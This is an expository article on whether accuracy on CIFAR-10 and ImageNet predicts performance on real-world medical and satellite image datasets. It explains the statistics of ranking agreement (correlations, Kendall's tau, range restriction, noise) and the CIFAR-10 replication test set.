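# Does accuracy on CIFAR-style benchmarks predict performance on real-world imaging datasets?

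## What CIFAR-10 is and what it is asked to predict

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs that researchers use to compare methods of image classification, the task of giving a picture the right label from a fixed list. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton put it together at the University of Toronto in 2009. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels and shows one of ten things: an airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. Researchers often try new network designs and training methods on CIFAR-10 first because a trial takes little computing time. If accuracy improves, they usually hope it will also improve on data with a practical use, such as medical scans and satellite images. Those images look very different from CIFAR-10 photographs, and experiments testing whether the improvement carries over have had different results depending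 on how much their data differed from CIFAR-10.

### Photographs from the web

The photographs come from Tiny Images, a collection of roughly 80 million pictures. Its makers entered about 75,000 terms from WordNet, a database of English words, into image search engines and shrank the results to 32 by 32 pixels (Barz and Denzler, 2019, *Do We Train on Test Data?*). Search results contain many mistakes, so the Toronto group paid students to check the images for each class and discard the wrong ones. The students also rejected line drawings and pictures with more than one prominent object.

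Each CIFAR-10 class has exactly 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, and no classes overlap. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* specifies that pickup trucks count as neither automobiles nor trucks. The related dataset CIFAR-100 is the same total size but has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. Both datasets are still in use, although Tiny Images, the collection they were drawn from, has been retracted. The UCI Machine Learning Repository notes that it was retracted because collections from the web may unintentionally contain sensitive material.

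Collecting the images from the web also left near-copies in the datasets. Barz and Denzler found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have a near-copy in the training set or elsewhere in the test set. ResNet-110, a standard network, made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test images with a near-copy in the training set, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the full test set, so a small part of any CIFAR score comes from memorizing training images.

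CIFAR-10's small images make experiments fast. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a method that reaches that accuracy in that time on an Nvidia A100. The best published method of 2011 reached 80.5%, and one measurement of human accuracy came to 94%. Fast training also makes it practical to confirm small improvements. Repeated runs typically vary with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, so confirming a gain of 0.02 points (two test images out of 10,000) takes about 133 runs. These take 7.3 minutes with Jordan's method, compared with 11.1 hours if each run takes an ordinary five minutes. A gain that small on CIFAR-10 may not matter on other data.

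Most researchers check their results against ImageNet, a larger collection of images from the web. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became standard, which has 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Its makers queried several search engines in several languages, then had crowd workers vote on whether each picture showed the object searched for. The makers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

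ImageNet's scale makes training slow. In *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) called it unwieldy because a single training run could take several days on modest hardware, and suggested that this is why so many people start with CIFAR.

### Images made for a task

CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are web-scraped benchmarks. Researchers built them to compare methods, using photographs that people had taken and posted for their own reasons. A real-world dataset consists of images collected for a practical task. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt made this distinction in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), after surveying the twelve datasets often used as the standard suite for testing whether ImageNet results transfer and finding that all twelve came from the web. They assembled six that did not, three of which appear below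 beside the benchmarks.

| Dataset | Image | Classes | Training images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | web photograph, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 50,000 | accuracy |
| ImageNet | web photograph, larger and of varying size | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | accuracy |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | close-up of a skin lesion | 2 | 46,372 | area under the ROC curve |
| APTOS 2019 Blindness | photograph of the back of the eye | 5 | 2,930 | quadratic weighted kappa |
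| EuroSAT | satellite tile | 10 | 21,600 | accuracy |

The most obvious difference is the sensor. Dermatologists often photograph lesions through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light, and eye clinics use a fundus camera, which photographs the retina through the pupil. The eye images come from different clinics with different cameras, so some of the variation between images is unrelated to the patient. EuroSAT uses images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which record 13 spectral bands, while an ordinary photograph has three colour channels. Fang and colleagues kept only the red, green and blue bands. A network trained on photographs takes three channels as input, so using all 13 requires rebuilding its first layer.

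Resolution affects which architecture (the layout of a network, such as its depth and width) makes sense. Jordan's fast network reduces a CIFAR image to a grid 31 positions across, then 15, then 7, then 3, leaving little information except about the image as a whole. The same layers would reduce a 512-pixel image to a grid about 63 positions across. Fang and colleagues used 512-pixel images, which have 256 times as many pixels as CIFAR images, in their best attempts at the eye task.

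The datasets also differ in who labels the images and how many images each label has. Almost anyone can tell a frog from a truck, but clinicians graded the eye photographs from 0 to 4 for the severity of diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. In the melanoma data, only 8.8% of the images are positive, so a program that always answers "benign" scores 91.2% accuracy and finds no cancer.

The organisers therefore scored melanoma entries by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly drawn malignant image a higher score than a randomly drawn benign one; guessing yields 0.5. For the eye grades they used quadratic weighted kappa, which takes account of how far off a wrong grade is:

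κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here k is the number of grades, Oᵢⱼ is the number of eyes with true grade i and predicted grade j, and Eᵢⱼ is the count expected by chance. The penalty for grading a healthy eye as 4 is sixteen times the penalty for grading it as 1. Both mistakes lower accuracy equally, so a method with higher accuracy than another can still have a lower kappa.

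Fang and colleagues also tried to measure the gap between web and real-world images using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by the statistics of a trained network's internal outputs. Their real-world datasets were further from ImageNet than the web-scraped ones, though the researchers treat this distance as a rough proxy.

### How a benchmark score picks a method

A researcher trains one network with the old method and another with the new one, on the same training images. A training method is any choice about how to train a classifier, such as the loss function (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) or augmentation (flipping, shifting or recolouring training images to add variety). The researcher should tune each method's hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) on validation images kept apart from the test set. CIFAR-10 has no validation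 split, so a careful researcher sets aside some of the training images for this. Both networks then label the 10,000 test images, and the one with higher accuracy is judged better.

Beating the best previous score on a benchmark is often enough for a research paper. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) explain that this assumes the winning model will also do better on real problems resembling the benchmark. They sampled 103 benchmark papers from major conferences and found that more than 65% tested on three datasets or fewer. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the best previous score as the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt.

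In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt recalls that researchers often searched for architectures on CIFAR-10 and scaled up to ImageNet only once they had a promising candidate. He cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results.

Researchers still use CIFAR-10 to study how networks generalize. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) studied which quantities, measured before testing, predict how much accuracy a network will lose on degraded images. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P, versions of the same pictures with added corruptions and perturbations. They found that the usefulness of a measure depended on the conditions, and they limit their conclusions to those datasets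 and networks.

Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, counted sudden jumps during training in how well a network's internal layers separate the classes. Networks with fewer jumps had higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The link nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10-C, even though its images are the CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur or frost added.

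### Three questions and two kinds of overfitting

"Does it work elsewhere?" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about benchmarks comes from answering one and reporting another.

- **Does the ranking hold on new images of the same kind?** To find out, somebody repeats the original collection procedure and tests existing networks on the fresh pictures. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar (2019) did this for both benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but networks that did better on the old test images also did better on the new ones.
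- **Does it hold on a different web dataset?** Jordan tested an improved way of flipping training images on CIFAR-10, found that it helped, and then asked whether the gain would generalise. The further test was on ImageNet, where it helped in some set-ups.
- **Does it hold on a real-world dataset?** This is the case of the clinic or the mapping agency. A good result for Jordan's flipping on ImageNet gives such a user some encouragement, but both datasets consist of web photographs of everyday objects.

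Test-set overfitting is one of two kinds of overfitting that can keep a benchmark result from carrying over to new images. Suppose method A beats method B by one point on the CIFAR-10 test set. Thousands of researchers have used the same 10,000 images to decide which ideas to keep, so A's lead may come from quirks of those images. If so, the lead would vanish on new photographs of frogs and trucks. Recht and colleagues doubt that test-set overfitting explains the drops in accuracy they found, which they attribute to slightly harder images.

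In dataset-level overfitting, model A is better at classifying small, centred photographs of everyday objects, including new ones, but has no advantage on retinal images. Testing on more CIFAR-style images therefore cannot reveal the problem. Liao and colleagues make a related distinction between internal validity, whether a result is sound within one benchmark, and external validity, whether progress on that benchmark carries over to other problems.

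Keeping the questions separate also resolves part of an apparent disagreement between Hardt and Fang and colleagues. Hardt argues that model rankings replicate surprisingly well even though accuracies do not, and that a better ImageNet model is generally better elsewhere. Fang and colleagues found little or no gain from newer architectures on four of their six datasets. Both findings can be right, because Hardt's main example of a very different dataset, ImageNot, is still a web dataset, although its makers built it from a noisy web crawl to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. Hardt's broader claim that better ImageNet models are generally better on other datasets is harder to reconcile with the real-world results.

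### Training from scratch, fine-tuning and frozen features

Experiments also differ in how they train the network for the target dataset, the one on which the chosen method will have to work. Training from scratch starts with random weights and uses only the target dataset. Fine-tuning takes a network already trained on another dataset, usually ImageNet, and continues training it on the target dataset. With frozen features, the researcher leaves the pretrained network unchanged, runs the target images through it, and trains only a simple classifier on the outputs.

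When a network is trained from scratch, its score reflects the architecture and the training method. After pretraining, the score also depends on what the network learned from the earlier dataset and how well that fits the new one, which can change how networks rank. Jithendrakumar fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained ResNets on CIFAR-10, and average accuracy fell from 85.5% with 18 layers to 79.6% with 50 and 74.0% with 101. Depth alone doesn't explain the drop, since a 110-layer ResNet that Barz and Denzler trained from scratch reached 94.7%. Jordan's small network also reaches 94% without pretraining. The pretrained ResNets probably scored lower because they were designed for much larger images and shrink their input early.

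How well ImageNet accuracy predicts results can also depend on how the networks are trained. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 500 architectures in which it predicted results poorly for networks trained from scratch and better for fine-tuned ones. Pretraining can help even when ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to which network to choose. Liao and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which starting from ImageNet weights improved performance, but picking a network with higher ImageNet accuracy was unlikely to improve it further.

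Much of the evidence about real-world images, including that of Fang and colleagues, uses ImageNet accuracy as the predictor, so the findings may not hold for CIFAR-10. Hardt reports that popular models rank in largely the same order on both benchmarks, and Fang and colleagues confirmed that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy do better after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. But the networks in that second result were pretrained on ImageNet, and researchers who use CIFAR-10 as a quick test usually train from scratch.

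Even close agreement between the benchmarks would leave a good deal open. Take Pearson's r, which measures how nearly two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. If r is a between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and b between ImageNet and some medical dataset, then r between CIFAR-10 and the medical dataset can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With invented values of 0.9 for a and 0.1 for b, the range is −0.34 to 0.52. CIFAR-10 could therefore be a better guide to the medical data than ImageNet, or a misleading one. Finding out which requires an experiment that uses CIFAR-10 itself.

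## How agreement between two rankings is measured

An experiment that tests whether CIFAR-10 predicts performance on another dataset produces two scores for each method, one on CIFAR-10 and one on the target dataset. Researchers usually summarize how well the two sets of scores agree with a single coefficient. They can choose from several, which can give very different impressions of the same data. The following invented example uses five training methods.

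| Method | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy | Benchmark rank | Target rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 80 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 94 | 84 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 93 | 81 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 92 | 83 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 90 | 70 | 5 | 5 |

A ranks first on the benchmark but fourth on the target, four points behind B, even though Pearson's r is 0.71, which many readers would call a fairly strong correlation.

### Correlation, slope and rank

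Write x for a method's benchmark score, y for its target score, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages. Then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

In the example, the top of the fraction is 30.6, and 26.9 of that comes from method E because it is far below average on both datasets. The two sums under the root are 14.8 and 125.2, so the bottom is √(14.8 × 125.2) = 43.0 and r = 30.6 / 43.0 = 0.71.

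Closeness to a straight line doesn't show how much a gain on the benchmark is worth, because r stays the same if all the differences between target scores shrink by a factor of a hundred. For that question there is the slope of the regression line, the straight line that fits the points best:

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = r × (spread of y / spread of x)

where spread means standard deviation. In the example b is 2.07, so one more point on the benchmark goes with about two more on the target. A high correlation can come with a slope near zero. If three methods score 90, 92 and 94 on the benchmark and 80.0, 80.1 and 80.2 on the target, r is exactly 1 and the slope is 0.05. The order carries over but the gains do not. For the melanoma images, Fang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.44 and a slope of 0.05 among networks with more than 70% ImageNet accuracy. With both scores on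 a scale from 0 to 100, ten more points on ImageNet go with half a point on melanoma.

R² is the share of the variance in target scores that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ŷᵢ is the score that the line predicts for method i. With a single predictor R² is just r squared, so 0.51 in the example. It's tempting to read that as "the benchmark is right about half the time", but R² has no such meaning.

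Someone who only wants to know whether the order survives can replace the scores with ranks. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on the ranks. Without ties it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods. The differences in the example are −3, 1, 0, 2 and 0, their squares add up to 14, and ρ is 0.3.

Kendall's τ comes from going through the methods two at a time. If the two datasets put C of the pairs in the same order and D in opposite orders, then

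τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five methods make ten pairs. The two rankings order six pairs the same way and four differently (A and B, A and C, A and D, and C and D), so τ is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

The value of r is much higher than ρ and τ because of E, which is ten points behind the next method on the target but only one place behind in the ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) points out that models affect r to different extents depending on the size of their scores, and that using ranks removes this dependence. With ranks, however, a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of ten.

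A person choosing a method mostly cares about the top of the list. A weighted version of τ gives the top extra weight, but ρ and ordinary τ do not. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) constructed two rankings, one with the higher τ and the other with the higher weighted τ. They used all three rank coefficients in their experiments, partly because weighted τ can be high when one model dominates and the rest are in no particular order.

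### The chance of ordering a pair wrongly

For a practical choice between two methods, the most useful number is the chance that the benchmark puts them in the wrong order. This follows directly from τ. Let w be the share of pairs that the two datasets order differently. Without ties, the remaining share 1 − w agrees, so τ = (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w, and therefore

w = (1 − τ) / 2

*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 data tables containing text, defines τ in this form. In the five-method example, w = (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4, which matches the four pairs out of ten.

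*EvalBuilder* (2026) reports pairwise accuracy, which is 1 − w. It leaves out pairs that tie on the reference benchmark, and it counts a tie on the benchmark under test as a mistake if the reference has a clear order.

Putting ρ into the formula in place of τ is an error. In the example, it would give (1 − 0.3)/2 = 0.35, but the misordered share of ten pairs must be a multiple of 10%. The formula works for τ because τ is calculated from counts of pairs, whereas Spearman's ρ depends on squared rank differences, which have no fixed relation to the number of misordered pairs. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) makes this error, giving ½(1 − ρ) as the probability of misranking behind its figures for ecology images. Since ρ is usually larger than τ when the relation is positive, the substitution usually makes a benchmark look more reliable than it is.

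A conversion exists for scores that follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning roughly an oval cloud of points with no outliers or curves. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, collect the two results it needs. With r as the correlation in the underlying population, the expected value of τ is (2/π) arcsin r, and ρ approaches (6/π) arcsin(r/2) as the number of methods grows. The first of these is known as Greiner's relation, after a paper of 1909. Solving the second for r and inserting the result into the first gives

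τ = (2/π) arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6))

| ρ | τ for normal scores | Pairs misordered, (1 − τ)/2 | Wrong figure, (1 − ρ)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 40% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 14% | 5% |

At ρ = 0.9, the wrong formula understates the risk by a factor of almost three. The conversion is only rough without the assumption of normality. Xu and colleagues also list inequalities that hold for any scores. By these inequalities, when the number of methods is large, a ρ of 0.5 is compatible with any τ from 0 to 0.67, so the share of misordered pairs could be anywhere from 17% to 50%. Counting the misordered pairs directly is better if the individual scores are available.

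Even a correct w is an average over all pairs, easy and hard. In the example, the benchmark correctly orders every pair that includes E but only two of the six pairs among A, B, C and D. For a researcher who would never have considered E, the benchmark is therefore right on only a third of the relevant pairs, which is worse than chance. w also does not measure how much accuracy is lost by a wrong choice, which depends on how far apart the methods are on the target.

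### Weak methods and narrow ranges

Without E, all three coefficients are negative (r = −0.42, ρ = −0.4, τ = −0.33), so the positive correlation came entirely from one weak method. This can easily happen in real comparisons, because researchers like to include an old network such as AlexNet for reference, and old networks tend to do badly on every dataset.

The general effect has been familiar to psychologists for a long time, because universities only learn how well an entrance test predicts grades for the applicants they admit. Among those applicants the test scores vary less, and the correlation is lower. If r is the correlation in the full group and u is the standard deviation of x in the selected group divided by that in the full group, the correlation to expect in the selected group is

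r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, r' is about 0.53. So a benchmark that correlates at 0.9 with a target across all methods, good and bad, may correlate at only 0.53 across recent ones, even if the relationship between the two datasets hasn't changed. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives the same formula rearranged to estimate the full correlation from the restricted one. The formula requires a straight-line relation with equal scatter around the line at every level.

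The statistics text *Direct Selection* reports a correlation of 0.66 between scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, among people who took both. Among those who scored more than 1,200 on the SAT, the correlation was 0.43. The standard deviation of SAT scores in this smaller group was 0.51 times its value in the full group, for which the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41.

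Fang and colleagues list every score, so the same calculation is possible for the melanoma images. Across all 19 of their networks, r between ImageNet accuracy and the melanoma score works out at 0.87. Keeping only the 14 networks above 70% cuts the spread of ImageNet accuracy to 0.48 of its full value, and the formula then predicts a correlation of 0.65. The reported value is 0.44. The relation probably bends, with the melanoma score improving more between poor and decent networks than between decent and excellent ones, which would help explain the lower value. Cutting off the low end of a straight line would leave its slope unchanged, but here the slope falls from about 0.15 for all the networks to 0.05 for the better ones. With only 14 networks, chance could also account for the gap.

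Rank correlations, like correlations of raw scores, can change when the range of quality is narrowed. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) compared automatic ratings of speech quality with human ratings, first over whole datasets and then within two or four bands of quality. Both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients within the bands differed markedly from those for the whole datasets.

*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* favours the full correlation over the restricted one. It quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it orders the people who passed. The examination had already been useful in excluding other candidates. Similarly, a benchmark that rules out poor methods is useful even if it can't order the good ones. But the restricted correlation is more relevant to someone choosing between five strong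 methods, who has no poor ones to rule out. A study should report both correlations and state which methods each covers.

Pooling different kinds of methods can also distort a correlation. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 networks that shared an architecture but were trained differently. They found that some correlations were weaker, stronger or reversed among networks with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. When this happens, a single coefficient for all the networks describes neither the adversarially trained ones nor the rest well.

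### Noise, ceilings and unequal treatment

Every score contains some luck. A network trained again from another random seed gets a slightly different accuracy, and so does the same network on another sample of test images. This noise pulls correlations towards zero. How far depends on the reliability of each set of scores, meaning the share of the variance between methods that would reappear if somebody repeated the measurement:

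reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The second line is the attenuation formula, which Charles Spearman published in 1904. Jordan's repeated runs on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.14 points. If the true accuracies of a group of leading methods have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, single runs have a reliability of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0196) = 0.67. If the target scores have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.9 would then show up as 0.66. Noise in the benchmark scores also flattens the slope, whereas noise in the target scores makes it less certain without biasing it.

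Noise affects rankings more when scores span a narrow range, because the true differences shrink and the noise does not. If scores have reliability R in a full group, their reliability in a selected group is 1 − (1 − R)/u², where u is the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by that in the full group. A reliability of 0.95 across all methods falls to 0.44 among the leading ones if u is 0.3.

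In the target dataset, a small test set is often the larger problem. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on m images is √(p(1 − p)/m). Fang and colleagues held out 732 eye photographs, so an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 1.5 points. Comparisons between methods tested on the same photographs are somewhat more reliable than this standard error suggests, because the same hard photographs lower every method's accuracy.

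Averaging several runs increases reliability. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, calculate the increase with the Spearman–Brown formula. If a single run has reliability R, the average of K runs has reliability KR/(1 + (K − 1)R). Averaging over five seeds would raise the reliability of 0.67 above to 0.91. However, more seeds don't reduce the error from a small test set, because every run uses the same test images.

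Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for noise without new data, but the result can be badly wrong when an estimated reliability is close to zero. Li and Ni computed two measures of how difficult each CIFAR-100 training image is, correlated them within each of the 100 classes, and applied this correction with reliabilities estimated from two seeds. In 70 classes the corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude, which is impossible, and the largest was about 24,000. Their own procedure applies the correction only if both reliabilities pass a significance test. In simulations with low reliability, it made no correction in 94% of runs with 20 units and in 12% of runs with 500. The units represented training images, but the arithmetic is the same for methods, and few studies compare 500 methods. Researchers comparing a dozen noisy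 methods are better off training more seeds.

The attenuation formula also assumes that luck on one dataset is independent of luck on the other. Fine-tuning the same pretrained network on both can violate that assumption, because a lucky pretraining run may help on both and raise the correlation.

The choice of target dataset also introduces chance. A clinic cares about skin images in general, but any one collection has its quirks. *STRABLE* analyzes two benchmarks of equal size that are independent samples from one population of datasets. It derives that, with many datasets in each, the two benchmarks disagree with each other on about twice as many pairs as either does with the ranking over the whole population. Some of the disagreement between a benchmark and a single target dataset therefore comes from the target dataset's quirks.

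**Saturation**, when scores are bunched near the maximum, makes noise an especially large problem. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, all 14 of Fang and colleagues' networks with over 60% ImageNet accuracy scored above 98.5%. Their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.18 points, and an accuracy of 99% on the 5,400 evaluation images has a standard error of 0.14 points, so much of the variation could be chance. The correlation between ImageNet and EuroSAT accuracy among these networks is 0.05, but this is weak evidence that better ImageNet networks are no better at satellite images in general, because EuroSAT is too easy to reveal much difference between them.

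**Unequal tuning** can hide a relation or create one. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings and tested their frozen features on 12 other web datasets. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with average accuracy on those datasets. When they used already published networks instead, the correlation was low and not statistically significant, because the networks differed in four training choices, such as label smoothing, which trains a network towards less confident answers. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but on the other datasets they mattered about as much as the difference between the worst and the best architecture. Tuning can also create agreement when a team tunes its favourite method carefully on both datasets and the other methods on neither.

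The choice of metric also affects how closely two rankings agree. On the melanoma dataset, Fang and colleagues found a stronger trend with ImageNet when they scored networks by accuracy than when they used the organisers' metric, the area under the ROC curve. Claßen and colleagues fine-tuned networks on eight medical datasets, tuning once for each of these metrics, and found that the choice affected which pretrained networks ranked highest. A study that reports only accuracy may therefore have measured agreement with a ranking that doctors would not use.

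### What a dozen methods can show

Most studies of this kind compare somewhere between ten and fifty methods, and the uncertainty is larger than readers tend to expect. The usual way to get a confidence interval for r is the Fisher transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

Values of z are close to normally distributed, so one gets a 95% interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting both ends back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1). If twelve methods give r = 0.5, then z is 0.55, the standard error is 0.33, and the 95% interval for r runs from −0.10 to 0.83. For the five invented methods, it runs from −0.46 to 0.98, so they give almost no information about the true correlation.

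The formula treats the methods as independent draws from a normal population, but real collections often contain several versions of one design. Fang and colleagues, for instance, include both VGG-13 and VGG-16, which are the same network at different depths. Near-duplicates add less information than separate designs would, so the true interval is usually wider than the formula gives.

The bootstrap gives an interval without relying on the normal distribution. It draws n methods at random from the n available, with repeats allowed, computes the coefficient, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. It works for ρ, τ and the slope too, but it can't make up for having few methods. In the five-method example, about a third of bootstrap samples leave out E, and the coefficient then depends only on the other four. Plotting the bootstrap results helps show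 whether the correlation depends heavily on one method.

With so few methods, a non-significant result often reflects only the small size of the study. Xu and colleagues give the variance of ρ as 1/(n − 1) when the two rankings are unrelated, where n is the number of methods. For twelve methods the standard deviation is 0.30, so ρ must reach about 0.59 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study with twelve methods would fail to detect it roughly six times out of ten.

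Kornblith and colleagues trained 16 networks from scratch on seven small datasets. The correlation between accuracy on those datasets and ImageNet accuracy was 0.29, which was not significant. The Fisher interval runs from −0.24 to 0.69, so ImageNet accuracy could be either useless or a decent guide for small datasets.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested each correlation by shuffling the scores many times and counting how often the shuffled data gave a larger coefficient, which is a sound method for 48 networks. But their charts show every correlation that missed the 5% significance level as 0. With 48 networks the cutoff is near 0.29, so a correlation of 0.27 appears as 0 and one of 0.30 appears as 0.30. Printing each coefficient with its confidence interval would avoid this.

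A statistically significant correlation can still be too weak to be useful. With 500 methods, a ρ of 0.1 is significant, but if the scores are normally distributed, the benchmark still ranks 47% of pairs in the wrong order.

### Log odds and a second predictor

A gain of one point is not worth the same everywhere. From 50% to 51%, a method removes one error in fifty. From 98% to 99% it removes half of them. Kornblith and colleagues therefore convert accuracies to log odds before averaging them or computing r:

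logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

Adding Δ to the logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^Δ, whatever the starting point. Going from 50% to 51% accuracy adds 0.04 to the logit, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. The logit transformation therefore spreads out scores near 100%, where a slope in percentage points can look flat even though errors are falling fast. It also amplifies the noise there, so it does not fix saturation. In the five-method example, the transformation lowers r from 0.71 to 0.62 but does not change ρ or τ, because it preserves the order of the scores.

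The last tool is for asking whether some other measurement would improve on the benchmark. Fit one regression that predicts target scores from benchmark scores alone, and a larger one that has a second predictor as well. The larger one always fits at least as well, even if the second predictor is random numbers, so the question is whether R² rises by more than chance would produce. The F-test compares the rise with the variance that remains unexplained:

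F = (R² with both − R² with one) / (1 − R² with both) × (n − 3)

Fang and colleagues converted accuracies to log odds and ran this test with ImageNet accuracy as the benchmark. The second predictor was a network's average score on their other five real-world datasets (camera-trap animals, proteins, moles, cassava leaves and satellite tiles). Adding it raises R² for the eye photographs from about 0.38 to 0.79. With 19 networks, that gives an F of 31, and chance alone would produce a value that large about four times in 100,000. The average score therefore contains information about a network's performance on eye photographs that its ImageNet accuracy lacks.

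They also ran the test the other way round, starting from the average over the five datasets and adding ImageNet accuracy. For the eye photographs, F was 4.6 with a p-value of 0.047, so ImageNet accuracy added a little information beyond that average. Both tests measure how well a line fits networks whose scores are already known. Predicting a new network's score is harder, and testing that would require leaving some networks out of the fit and then predicting their scores.

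## Cases where the ranking held on new web images

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) tested whether classifiers had overfit to the CIFAR-10 test images, which researchers had been using for almost ten years. They collected about 2,000 new images in the same way as the originals and ran 30 existing classifiers on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they expanded the CIFAR-10 test to 34 classifiers and ran the same kind of test for ImageNet.

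### A second test set for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 uses only some of the pictures that Tiny Images holds for each search term, so similar ones were left over. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy in Tiny Images, and Recht and colleagues used these copies to identify the search terms behind each class. The most common term among the airplanes is "stealth bomber", so a new test set full of ordinary airliners would not have matched the original. For the new test set, they used the 25 most common terms in each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and matched the share of each term.

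One researcher took the role of the students who had labelled the original dataset, looking through the existing images for each term and picking about 9,000 candidates according to the original written instructions. A second researcher removed the unclear ones. The team drew the final set from the rest and removed any image with a near-copy in CIFAR-10. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was finished, so the classifiers' mistakes couldn't influence the choice.

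| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 6 | 5 |
| DARC | 96.6 | 89.5 | 7.1 | 12 | 16 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 23 | 24 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 30 | 30 |
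| Random features | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 | 34 | 34 |

AutoAugment and Cutout are forms of augmentation. Random features, the weakest method, uses a single layer of filters sampled from image patches instead of learned ones. DARC fell by four places, and no other classifier moved further. Across all 34 classifiers, the scores lie close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

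The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.63 to 1.76. By this line, a network with 93% accuracy on the old images gets 84.5% on the new ones, and a network with 97% gets 91.2%, so a four-point lead grows to almost seven points.

The order of 25 of the 561 pairs of classifiers differs between the two test sets, which makes Kendall's τ 0.91. All 25 pairs were less than one point apart on the original test set. About 130 pairs were that close, so roughly one in five of them switched places. Some of the switches are probably due to chance, since an accuracy of 90% measured on 2,000 images has a standard error of 0.7 points.

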